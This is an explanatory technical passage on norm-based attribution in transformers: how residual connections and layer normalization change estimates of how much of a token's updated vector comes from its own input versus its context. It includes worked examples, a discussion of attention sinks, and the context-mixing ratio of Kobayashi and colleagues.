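# Norm-Based Attribution of the Transformer Attention Block: Residual Connections and the Share of a Token's Own Input

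## How a transformer layer combines a token's own vector with its context

Norm-based attribution estimates how much each part of a text contributes to what a language model computes at one place in that text. It applies to transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment and updates each list many times, using the lists of the other words. The method splits an updated list into a sum of parts, one per word, and measures the size of each part. Researchers can then estimate how much of the updated list still comes from the word itself and how much comes from the words around it. The method relies on the fact that most of the arithmetic inside a transformer layer is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices.

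### Tokens as vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers), in a table learned during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation and used vectors of 512 numbers; large models today use thousands. The table holds a single vector for "bank", whether the sentence is about rivers or loans, so the rest of the network has to use the context to distinguish the two meanings.

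A stack of layers does that work. The original transformer had six in the half that reads the source sentence, and Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, counts 61 in DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model from December 2024. Each layer takes in one vector per position in the text and outputs a vector of the same size for each position. After the last layer, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

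For a given layer and position, the same-position input, or the token's own input, is the vector that enters the layer at that position. The context is the set of vectors at all other positions that the model can use there. In BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in blanked-out words, every position can use every other. A model that writes text from left to right can use only the current position and earlier ones, because it is trained to predict the later tokens.

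Above the first layer, a token's "own" input can include information from other tokens. The vector at the position of "bank" probably already contains some information from "river", and all of it still counts as the token's own input to the next layer.

### One attention head, step by step

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. A layer runs several copies of it in parallel, called heads, and each head has four learned matrices: query, key, value and output.

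Let xᵢ be the vector at the position under study and xⱼ the vector at any position it can use, including itself. The head multiplies xᵢ by the query matrix to get a query and each xⱼ by the key matrix to get a key. Queries and keys are short vectors, with 64 numbers each in the original transformer. The head then scores each position by taking the dot product of the query and that position's key, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides each score by √64 = 8, because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the next step, the softmax, with almost no training signal. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total. This gives the attention weights αᵢⱼ, which are each between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

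The other two matrices determine what travels. The value matrix W_V turns each xⱼ into a value vector of 64 numbers, and the output matrix W_O turns that back into a vector of full size. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write the two steps as one function:

f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here b_V is a learned constant vector, and f(x) is the transformed vector. The output of the head at position i is the weighted sum

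Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

If a head at "bank" gives weight 0.7 to "river" and 0.3 to "bank" itself, it adds 0.7 times the transformed vector of "river" to 0.3 times the transformed vector of "bank". Software usually sums the weighted value vectors first and then applies W_O, which gives the same result.

The query and key matrices determine which positions a head draws from, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that these two functions are completely separable. They also clarify how the heads combine. Vaswani and colleagues described joining the 64-number results of their eight heads into one list of 512 numbers and multiplying it by a single large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into eight blocks, one per head, turns the same calculation into a sum of eight separate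 head outputs. The joined form is faster to compute, but the sum matters for attribution because it shows how much of the attention output each head and each position supplied.

### The residual connection and the residual stream

The layer does not put the attention output in the place of the old vector. It adds the two:

xᵢ + Attention(xᵢ, X)

where X stands for all the vectors that the position can use. This addition is the residual connection. It carries the token's own input past the attention step untouched, however the heads spread their weights.

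Elhage and colleagues described the residual connections as forming a residual stream, a running sum at each position. The sum starts as the embedding, and every part of every layer adds its output to it. Later parts read from this sum, and what one layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads remove information by writing the negative of what they read. They worked the idea out on toy models with at most two layers and left normalization aside. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) have since used it to analyze much larger models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

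### The feed-forward layer

After attention comes a second sublayer, the feed-forward layer. In the original transformer it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to return to 512:

FFN(x) = max(0, x W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward layer has its own residual connection. Newer models use a smoother activation function, and many split the layer into "experts", of which only a few run for any given token; DeepSeek V3 has 256 per layer and runs nine. In all these versions, the feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It can transform context already at a position, but only attention can bring context in from other positions.

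### Vector norms and normalization

The norm of a vector is its length. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5.

If layer after layer adds to the same vector, its norm can drift, and deep networks then become hard to train. Transformers therefore contain normalization steps that bring vectors to a standard size. The older kind is layer normalization, or LayerNorm. For a vector a with n entries, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

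LayerNorm(a) = (a − μ) / σ ⊙ γ + β

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication; γ and β are learned vectors that rescale and shift each coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. Their RMSNorm leaves it out:

RMSNorm(a) = a / RMS(a) ⊙ γ, with RMS(a) = √((a₁² + … + aₙ²) / n)

In their tests, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. It has since become more common than LayerNorm. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families among the models that use it.

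RMS(a) is the Euclidean norm of a divided by √n, so RMSNorm gives every vector the norm √n before scaling by γ. LayerNorm does the same. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into roughly (0.85, 1.13), while LayerNorm turns it into (−1, 1); both results have norm √2. Under either method, (30, 40) gives the same result as (3, 4). Normalization discards the vector's overall length but not the proportions among the parts that went into it, which attribution aims to measure.

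### Post-norm and pre-norm

Designers have put the normalization in two main places. With F for either sublayer, attention or feed-forward, the two designs are:

Post-norm: y = Norm(x + F(x))

Pre-norm: y = x + F(Norm(x))

The original transformer and BERT are post-norm. GPT-2 popularized pre-norm in 2019, and most large language models since then, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, have used it. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a fully documented model with 1.6 billion parameters, still calls it the standard placement. Pre-norm layers don't normalize the residual stream itself, so these models apply a final normalization before computing the scores for the next token.

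Developers switched because pre-norm models are easier to train. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that at the start of training, a post-norm model has very large gradients (the signals used to adjust each weight) near its output. Developers therefore had to use warm-up, which means starting with tiny adjustments and slowly increasing them. On a German–English translation task, a post-norm model scored about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Pre-norm models could match the usual results without warm-up.

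Some models depart from the pre-norm rule. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes a sublayer's output before adding it to the input (y = x + Norm(F(x))). Google's Gemma 3 normalizes both before and after attention, and *KiteNorm* (2026) describes renewed interest in post-norm itself.

The placement of layer normalization matters a good deal for attribution. A post-norm block adds the token's own vector to the attention output and then normalizes the sum. In a pre-norm block, the attention heads take normalized vectors as input, but the residual connection carries the token's unnormalized vector, whose length usually grows with depth.

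Some recent models change the residual addition itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several parallel residual streams at each position. Each layer mixes these streams with a small matrix, then adds its own output. The matrix has non-negative entries, and its rows and columns each sum to 1, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a method called Attention Residuals, in which the input to a layer is a softmax-weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs, whereas a pre-norm model would give each of them the same weight.

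In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) name DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as models that adopt designs of this kind. Their experiments with models of different shapes, each with about 400 million parameters, suggest why. Going from 16 layers to 32 narrower ones made a standard pre-norm model slightly worse, raising its prediction error (loss) from 2.759 to 2.782, but improved a model with several mixed streams, lowering its loss from 2.729 to 2.699.

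These designs recombine vectors from the same position, and information from other positions still enters only through attention. A token's own input can therefore still be distinguished from its context, but its own vector no longer passes through with a weight of exactly one.

### Two routes for the token's own input

In the ordinary designs, the attention block (attention with its residual connection and normalization) has a simple structure. For a post-norm model such as BERT, the sum that goes into the normalization is

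yᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ≠ᵢ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) + Σₕ αᵢᵢ f(xᵢ) + xᵢ

where h runs over the heads, each with its own α and f. The first term comes from the context. The other two come from the token itself, once because the position attends to itself and once through the residual connection. In a pre-norm model the heads work on Norm(xⱼ) and Norm(xᵢ), and the final xᵢ stays as it is. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that the split survives the normalization as well, so that the output of the whole block is still a sum with one vector per input token.

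The token's own input also sets the query, so it affects every attention weight in the row, but this influence is not a term in the sum. If "bank" were changed to "shore", the head might draw more or less from "river", and whatever it drew would still count as context. Norm-based attribution treats the weights as given and divides up only what the block adds together. That is reasonable for describing what the block's output consists of, but it would be a poor basis for predicting the effect of swapping the token.

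Attention weights alone do not show how much of a layer's output comes from the token itself and how much from its context, although for years the usual way to look inside a transformer was to plot these weights as a grid and read each one as a contribution. As an invented example, suppose a layer has one head, the token's own vector is (3, 4), and the head gives weight 0.2 to the token's own position and 0.8 to a neighbor. Let the transformed vectors be (1, 0) for the token and (0, 1) for the neighbor. The neighbor has 80 percent of the attention weight, but it adds only 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.8), with norm 0.8. The token itself supplies 0.2 × (1, 0) + (3, 4) = (3.2, 4), with norm 5.1. If the neighbor's transformed vector were (0, 50) instead, it would add (0, 40), with norm 40, even though the attention weights would be the same.

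## Why attention weights are not contributions: measuring the weighted vectors

In the late 2010s, many researchers compared attention weights with grammar or word meaning to find out what transformers had learned. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) objected that these studies ignored the transformed vectors that the weights multiply, and proposed a measure that includes them.

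### From weights to weighted vectors

A head's output is the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), which has one term for each position. Kobayashi and colleagues measured each position's contribution by the norm of its term, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. Because the weight is positive, this norm equals αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖, the weight times the length of the transformed vector. If all the transformed vectors in a head had the same length, weights and norms would rank the tokens identically. How much the two measures differ therefore depends on how much the lengths vary and whether they vary systematically.

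For a whole layer, the method adds up a token's terms across the heads before taking the norm: ‖Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)‖. If two heads add opposite vectors from the same token, the vectors therefore cancel and the token contributes nothing, although each head's norm could be large. Kobayashi and colleagues left out the constant vector that BERT adds after summing the heads, because it doesn't depend on the tokens.

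### The separator token in BERT

They tested the measure on BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They used 992 sequences from Wikipedia, averaging 122 tokens, each made of two consecutive paragraphs. BERT's input format puts a special token, [CLS], at the start of each sequence and another, [SEP], after each paragraph.

The coefficient of variation of ‖f(x)‖ (its standard deviation divided by its mean) averaged 0.22 across the heads, so a transformed vector's length was typically within about 22 percent of the average. This spread is modest, but in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of the variation came from the value and output matrices, which stretch some directions more than others. The vectors entering the layers had a coefficient of only 0.12, probably because layer normalization had just evened out their lengths.

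For some tokens, the transformed vector tended to be shorter when the attention weight was larger, so differences in length did more than add random noise to the weights. Kobayashi and colleagues computed rank correlations between α and ‖f(x)‖, on a scale from −1 to 1, and found −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. For ordinary tokens, weight and length were almost unrelated, so the weight remains a rough guide to which of them contribute most.

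This cancellation explained an earlier puzzle. Kevin Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that [SEP] received very large weights in BERT, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions of masked words. They suggested that a head puts its weight on [SEP] as a "no-op" (a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing) when nothing in the text is relevant to it. The weights alone could not show how this would work, since a head that puts 90 percent of its weight on [SEP] would be expected to copy a great deal from it.

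A head that puts most of its attention weight on [SEP] copies very little from it if [SEP]'s transformed vector is short. Suppose that vector has length 0.5 and all the others have length 5. With a weight of 0.9, [SEP] adds a vector of length 0.45. The other tokens share the remaining 0.1 and together add at most 0.5, so the head's output cannot be longer than 0.95. The same head could produce an output of length 5 by putting all its weight on one ordinary token. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero, but it can put the weight on a token with a short transformed vector, where it has little effect. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, derives the general rule that a head's output is no longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths. When this bound is small, the head barely changes the residual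 stream.

### Common and rare words

[SEP], periods and commas are all very frequent, so Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether frequency in general had the same effect. They ranked words by how often they occur in BERT's training data, with rank 1 for the most common, and averaged each token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector over all 144 heads. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors (rank and length correlated at 0.75) but received about the same attention (rank and weight correlated at 0.06).

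Special tokens and punctuation account for part of the contrast. Without them, the correlations were 0.69 for the length and 0.28 for the weight. Both still tend to be larger for rarer words in BERT, but the tendency is much stronger for the length, so a plot of weights would miss most of this difference between common and rare words.

### A test against human word alignments

The results so far showed only that the norms differ from the weights. To check which was better, Kobayashi and colleagues turned to translation, where they could compare both with sentence pairs in which people had marked which German word corresponds to which English word. A translation transformer has attention heads that connect each position in the translation to the source sentence, and earlier studies had found the alignments in these heads' weights to be noisy.

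The team trained a German-to-English model five times from different random starting points. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the largest norm. They matched the German word in two ways, to the English word the model was about to produce and to the one it had just taken as input. The table gives the alignment error rates in percent, where lower is better.

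| English word matched | Layers compared | By weight | By norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next output word | Average of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Next output word | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Current input word | Average of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Current input word | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

The norm did better in every row. Its best result falls between the results of two word-alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). The main reason, as in BERT, was that the end-of-sentence token drew heavy weights but had a short transformed vector. In a second model with eight heads per layer instead of four, the best-layer gap was wider, 38.7 against 26.3.

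Picking the best layer requires knowing the correct alignments, so Kobayashi and colleagues also tried picking the layer with the largest average norm. For input words, this was the best layer, with an error rate of 25.0. For output words, the error rate was 83.0, far worse than the average layer's, and they left the reason to future work. A large norm shows that a layer draws heavily on a source word, but that word may not be the match a researcher is looking for. The test also doesn't show that the translations depended on the vectors with large norms, because the researchers didn't remove any of them.

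### Attention sinks in current language models

In current language models, the counterpart to [SEP] is the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the weight from most other positions although it carries little information. It is often the first token of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the highest weight in 98 percent of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models.

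A token's attention weight may have nothing to do with what the token is. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that later tokens gave the first position an average weight of 0.563 in layers 4 to 11 of the smallest GPT-2. Erasing the first token's embedding left the average at 0.561, but replacing the first position's encoding vector with the second's cut it to 0.017. They also noted that other architectures still have attention sinks despite each lacking at least one of the components responsible in GPT-2, so the cause must differ between models.

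In most cases that researchers have measured, the sink's value vector is short. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared the first token's value vector with the typical one in the same head, in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The median ratio of their lengths was between 0.05 and 0.30. If a head does nothing while concentrating its weight on one token, that token's vector has to be short. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved a bound: if the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value vector is longer than V and the head's output is no longer than δ, then

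‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink receives 95 percent of the attention weight, with V = 5 and δ = 0.2, the sink's vector can have a length of at most 0.47.

The short value vector often comes from a very long token vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early layers in Llama and Qwen models write enormous numbers into a few coordinates of the first token's vector. RMSNorm then divides the vector by its size, which shrinks all the other coordinates to almost zero, so the heads receive nearly the same vector whatever the first token was. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, found that the value matrix maps this fixed vector to almost zero. When they replaced the sink's normalized vector with an average computed in advance, the model performed as well as before.

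Ranking tokens by the norms of their residual stream vectors would therefore place the sink far too high. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes the same mismatch in DeepSeek-14B, where the first token's vector is several orders of magnitude longer than normal but its key and value vectors are shorter. Norm-based attribution avoids this error by taking the norm after applying the value and output matrices.

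### Does a short vector make little difference?

Removing the short vectors tests their importance more directly than measuring them does. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, set the first token's value vector to zero in two Qwen models. Zeroing it only in heads that gave the first token more than 75 percent of their weight on average changed Qwen3-8B's mean score on nine benchmarks from 70.36 to 70.38. Zeroing it in every head lowered the mean to 64.10, and lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 75.42 to 50.27. Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing it in every head negligible, which is fair for the larger Qwen3-14B (66.91 to 65.90) but hardly for the 8B model. The first token's value vector evidently matters in some heads, so it would be a mistake to discard the first token from every analysis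 as a mere sink.

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared weights and norms at the level of whole heads. The researchers scored the heads of 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models in 12 ways, then switched off those that looked inactive and checked the effect on MMLU. When they chose heads by their average attention weight on the first token, they could switch off 4.61 percent of heads while keeping accuracy within one percent of the original. With the best of the other scores for each model, they could switch off 12.18 percent.

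Picking the best score separately for each model makes the second figure look better. Still, one score, the average norm of the head's output relative to other heads in its layer, came first in 8 of the 14 models. The weight on the first token was slightly better in three. The largest gap was in OLMo 2, where the weight identified 0.4 to 2.1 percent of heads and the output norm identified 8 to 21 percent. These norms measure a head's whole output before the output matrix is applied, so the result doesn't directly test the token-by-token measure, but it does support that measure's assumption that a short vector usually makes little difference.

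### Sinks that add a constant vector

Some sinks have long value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a sink can dominate a head's output at many positions. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in DINOv2, an image transformer. Sinks in its early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, they found what they call "broadcast" sinks, which had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position in the image.

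Zeroing the short vectors changed the image's final representations very little, while zeroing the broadcast vectors changed them substantially. Fesser and colleagues then swapped in the broadcast vector that the same head produced for a different image. This did much less damage than inserting an ordinary token's vector, which suggests that the broadcast vector is largely the same for every image.

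Norm-based attribution gives a no-op sink a contribution close to zero and a broadcast sink a large one. Both values correctly describe what makes up the head's output, but a vector that is the same for every input contains no information about this particular input. Counting it as context therefore overstates how much information a position has received from its surroundings. Kobayashi and colleagues left out BERT's constant output vector because it is unrelated to how tokens interact. The same argument applies to the constant part of a sink's vector, which a researcher could estimate by averaging over many texts and then subtract.

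It is less clear how much this matters in language models. Su and colleagues review research that treats sinks as a fixed bias added to the attention output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that even short sink vectors act as such a bias in models that combine text with other media. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's short vector tends to point slightly away from the other value vectors, with a typical cosine of −0.1 to −0.2 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). A small vector that always points the same way could add up over many layers, and a norm does not measure direction. But Fu and colleagues removed these vectors from the heads with the strongest sinks and saw no overall loss, so the effect on benchmark scores is probably small in ordinary text models.

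Newer designs let heads contribute almost nothing in other ways. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the softmax has an extra learned term with no value vector, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate, computed from the token's own vector, that can be close to zero. The weighted vectors have to include this gate, or they will overstate every contribution from a head whose gate is close to zero. Gates may also change which kind of sink a model has. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with gates, no-op sinks disappeared, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. They did not run the experiment on language models.

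### What attention alone leaves out

All these measurements divide up only the output of attention, so they omit the vector xᵢ that the residual connection adds. The omission is significant. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues measured an average norm of 19.93 for the vectors entering a layer, while the transformed vectors in one head of the second layer averaged 4.00 before the attention weights shortened them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the attention block sums the outputs of 12 heads, but the residual connection adds the longer vector without shortening it.

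A context-mixing ratio computed from attention alone can therefore be high in a layer that barely changes its input. In the extreme case of no-op heads, most of their tiny output may come from other tokens, while the vector that leaves the layer is still almost entirely the token's own. Kobayashi and colleagues planned to analyze the rest of the transformer next, and their 2021 paper added the residual connection and the normalization to the analysis.

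## Splitting the attention block's output into one vector per input token

To bring the residual connection and the normalization into the analysis, Kobayashi and colleagues had to write the output of the whole attention block as a sum in which every term belongs to one input token:

x̃ᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢ(xⱼ) + constant

Here x̃ᵢ is the vector that leaves the block at position i, and the norm of Fᵢ(xⱼ) is the contribution of token j to it. The derivation of Fᵢ follows the vectors through attention, residual addition and normalization, which is the order BERT uses. Pre-norm models need a slightly different derivation, given at the end of this section.

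This example uses an invented block with one head and four-dimensional vectors, small enough to check by hand. The token under study has the input (3, −3, 0, 0) and an identical transformed vector, and the head gives it an attention weight of 0.1. Context token A has weight 0.6 and the transformed vector (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5). Context token B has weight 0.3 and the transformed vector (0, 0, 2, −2). The normalization weights γ are (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), and β is zero.

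### Attention and the residual connection

Attention is already a sum over heads and positions. Adding up the heads first collects everything that comes from token j into one vector:

aᵢⱼ = Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)

Attention(xᵢ, X) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

In the example, A supplies 0.6 × (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) = (0, 0, 0.3, −0.3), B supplies (0, 0, 0.6, −0.6), and the token itself supplies (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0).

The residual connection then adds xᵢ to the token's own term. The vector that goes into the normalization is therefore

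y = Σⱼ yⱼ, with yⱼ = aᵢⱼ for every context token and yᵢ = aᵢᵢ + xᵢ for the token itself.

The example gives yᵢ = (3.3, −3.3, 0, 0) and y = (3.3, −3.3, 0.9, −0.9).

The token's two vectors, aᵢᵢ and xᵢ, are added into a single term, so they can partly cancel. If the token's transformed vector were (−3, 3, 0, 0), the head would remove a tenth of what the residual connection carries, and yᵢ would shrink to (2.7, −2.7, 0, 0). A measure based on attention alone would give the same result in both cases, because the two transformed vectors have the same length.

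### The distributive law of layer normalization

Normalization looks like an obstacle. It divides by a standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that layer normalization nevertheless splits into one term per input, and they called this its "distributive law". The derivation takes four lines:

LayerNorm(y) = (y − μ(y)) / σ(y) ⊙ γ + β

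= (Σⱼ yⱼ − μ(Σⱼ yⱼ)) / σ(y) ⊙ γ + β

= (Σⱼ yⱼ − Σⱼ μ(yⱼ)) / σ(y) ⊙ γ + β

= Σⱼ [(yⱼ − μ(yⱼ)) / σ(y) ⊙ γ] + β

The second line writes y as the sum of its parts. The third uses the fact that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, which holds because the coordinates can be added in any order before dividing by n. The last line divides each part by σ(y) separately. This gives the same result as dividing their sum, because σ(y) is a single number that the model computes from the full sum. Multiplication by γ distributes over the parts in the same way, coordinate by coordinate. The shift β is added once and is not assigned to any token.

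Each part therefore passes through the function

g(v) = (v − μ(v)) / σ(y) ⊙ γ

The standard deviation in g is always that of the full vector y, even when g is applied to only a small part of y. In the example, σ(y) is 2.42, and the normalized vector before scaling by γ is (1.36, −1.36, 0.37, −0.37). Applying layer normalization separately to the context part (0, 0, 0.9, −0.9) and the token's own part (3.3, −3.3, 0, 0) would divide each by its own standard deviation, giving both a length of 2 before scaling. This would remove the difference in size that the method is supposed to measure, and the two parts would no longer add up to the normalized vector of y.

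Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà put the same identity in matrix form in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022):

LayerNorm(y) = (1 / σ(y)) L y + β

The matrix L first subtracts the mean and then scales by γ. The part that subtracts the mean has (n − 1)/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. L is the same for every input, so applying it to a sum of vectors gives the same result as applying it to each vector and adding the results. If a token supplies a vector with the same number in every coordinate, such as (5, 5, 5, 5), L turns it into zero, however large its norm. All the vectors in the worked example have a mean of zero, so subtracting the mean leaves them unchanged.

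The split is exact, but it describes a single run of the model. Arras, Puri and colleagues point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that decompositions of this kind treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants.

A researcher can check an implementation by adding up the vectors and comparing the sum with the block's actual output. In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on a related method that also holds the attention weights and the normalization's divisor at their observed values. Their method splits the score of each generated token rather than a vector, and traces that score back through every layer of nine models that process video and sound. Over 74,771 generated tokens, the sum of the parts matched the actual score with an average error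 of 0.11 percent. Cascone and colleagues add that an accurate sum does not by itself show that the attribution is right, since a wrong division of the same total would also add up.

### The context-mixing ratio

Putting the steps together gives the output of the whole post-norm block:

x̃ᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ g(aᵢⱼ) + g(aᵢᵢ) + g(xᵢ) + β

So Fᵢ(xⱼ) is g(aᵢⱼ) for a context token and g(aᵢᵢ + xᵢ) for the token itself. Kobayashi and colleagues grouped these terms into two vectors, a context part and a same-position part:

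cᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ g(aᵢⱼ)

pᵢ = g(aᵢᵢ) + g(xᵢ)

They called the length of cᵢ the context-mixing effect and the length of pᵢ the preserving effect. The context-mixing ratio compares the two:

rᵢ = ‖cᵢ‖ / (‖cᵢ‖ + ‖pᵢ‖)

The ratio is 0 when the context part has length zero, and 50 percent when the two parts are equally long. In the example, cᵢ is (0, 0, 0.19, −0.19), with length 0.26, and pᵢ is (1.36, −1.36, 0, 0), with length 1.93. The ratio is 0.26 / 2.19, or 12 percent.

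The ratio's denominator is the sum of the two parts' lengths, not the length of the output, so the ratio doesn't depend on how the parts combine. In the example, the output is only 1.95 long because the two parts are at right angles. If two long parts of equal length pointed in nearly opposite directions, the output would be very short, but the ratio would still be 50 percent.

The standard deviation does not affect the ratio, because both parts contain the factor 1/σ(y) and it cancels. In the example, the lengths of the undivided vectors (0, 0, 0.45, −0.45) and (3.3, −3.3, 0, 0) give the same ratio, 0.45 / 3.75, or 12 percent. Normalization can therefore change the ratio of a post-norm block only by subtracting the mean and scaling with γ.

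The standard deviation affects the individual lengths. Each position has its own σ(y), which all contributions to that position share, so two tokens' contributions to the same position can be compared directly. But if one token contributes a vector of length 0.2 at one position and 0.4 at another, some or all of the difference may come from the two standard deviations.

Computing the ratio takes much less memory than computing every Fᵢ(xⱼ). For a text of 122 tokens, each layer of BERT-base has 14,884 pairs of positions with a vector of 768 numbers for each pair, or about 11 million numbers in total. Computing the ratio requires only pᵢ, one vector per position, because subtracting pᵢ and the constants from the block's output gives the context part.

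### Five versions of the ratio

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio in five ways, two using attention weights and three using norms, to see how much each component changes the result.

The attention-weight version is the share of a head's weight that goes to other positions, averaged over the heads:

(1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ≠ᵢ αʰᵢⱼ

where H is the number of heads. The attention-norm version uses the weighted vectors but still leaves out the residual connection:

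‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ‖ / (‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ‖ + ‖aᵢᵢ‖)

The half-share version goes back to weights and makes an assumption about the residual connection. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema had assumed in 2020, in their work on rollout (which combines the maps of successive layers), that attention and the residual connection each supply half of the output. They therefore replaced the table of attention weights A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the table with 1 for each token's own position and 0 elsewhere. For each head, the ratio becomes

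Σⱼ≠ᵢ 0.5 αʰᵢⱼ / (Σⱼ 0.5 αʰᵢⱼ + 0.5)

The weights add up to 1, so the denominator is 1 and the result is half the attention-weight version. It cannot exceed 50 percent, whatever vectors the block adds. Kobayashi and colleagues objected that nothing justified the equal shares.

The residual-norm version replaces this assumption with the actual vector:

‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ‖ / (‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ‖ + ‖aᵢᵢ + xᵢ‖)

The full-block version is rᵢ as defined above, with every vector passed through g. The table shows all five for the worked example. In each row, the ratio is the context figure divided by the sum of the two figures.

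| Version | Label in the 2021 paper | Context | Token itself | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | ATTN-W | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Attention norms | ATTN-N | 1.27 | 0.42 | 75% |
| Weights with an assumed half share | ATTNRES-W | 0.45 | 0.55 | 45% |
| Norms with the residual | ATTNRES-N | 1.27 | 4.67 | 21% |
| Norms with residual and normalization | ATTNRESLN-N | 0.26 | 1.93 | 12% |

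The ratio falls from 90 to 75 percent because the context's transformed vectors are shorter than the token's own. Token A receives most of the attention weight, but its transformed vector has a length of 0.71, compared with 4.24 for the token under study. Token A therefore contributes less than token B, which has a smaller weight.

The fall to 45 percent comes entirely from the assumption of equal shares, which halves the 90 percent whatever the transformed vectors and input are.

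The effect of the residual connection is clearer from comparing the two norm versions, where the context's share is 75 percent without the connection and 21 percent with it. The context figure is 1.27 in both versions, but the token's own figure grows elevenfold, from 0.42 to 4.67, because the residual connection adds the full input to the tenth of it that came through attention. The half-share version understates this effect in the example because it weights the residual vector and the whole attention output equally, although their lengths are 4.24 and 1.34.

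The last drop in the ratio, from 21 to 12 percent, comes from γ. The context vectors lie entirely in the third and fourth coordinates, which γ halves, while the token's own vector lies in the first two, which γ does not change. With γ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), the ratio would instead rise from 21 to 35 percent, and with equal weights in all coordinates it would stay at 21, so normalization does not necessarily lower the ratio. Only measurements can show which case is typical of trained models. In BERT-base, the average ratio is 97 percent by attention weights and 19 percent for the full block.

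With several heads, the weight versions count every head equally, even a no-op head. The norm versions add the heads' vectors before taking the norm, so a head with a tiny output has little influence on the result.

### Summed context and separate norms

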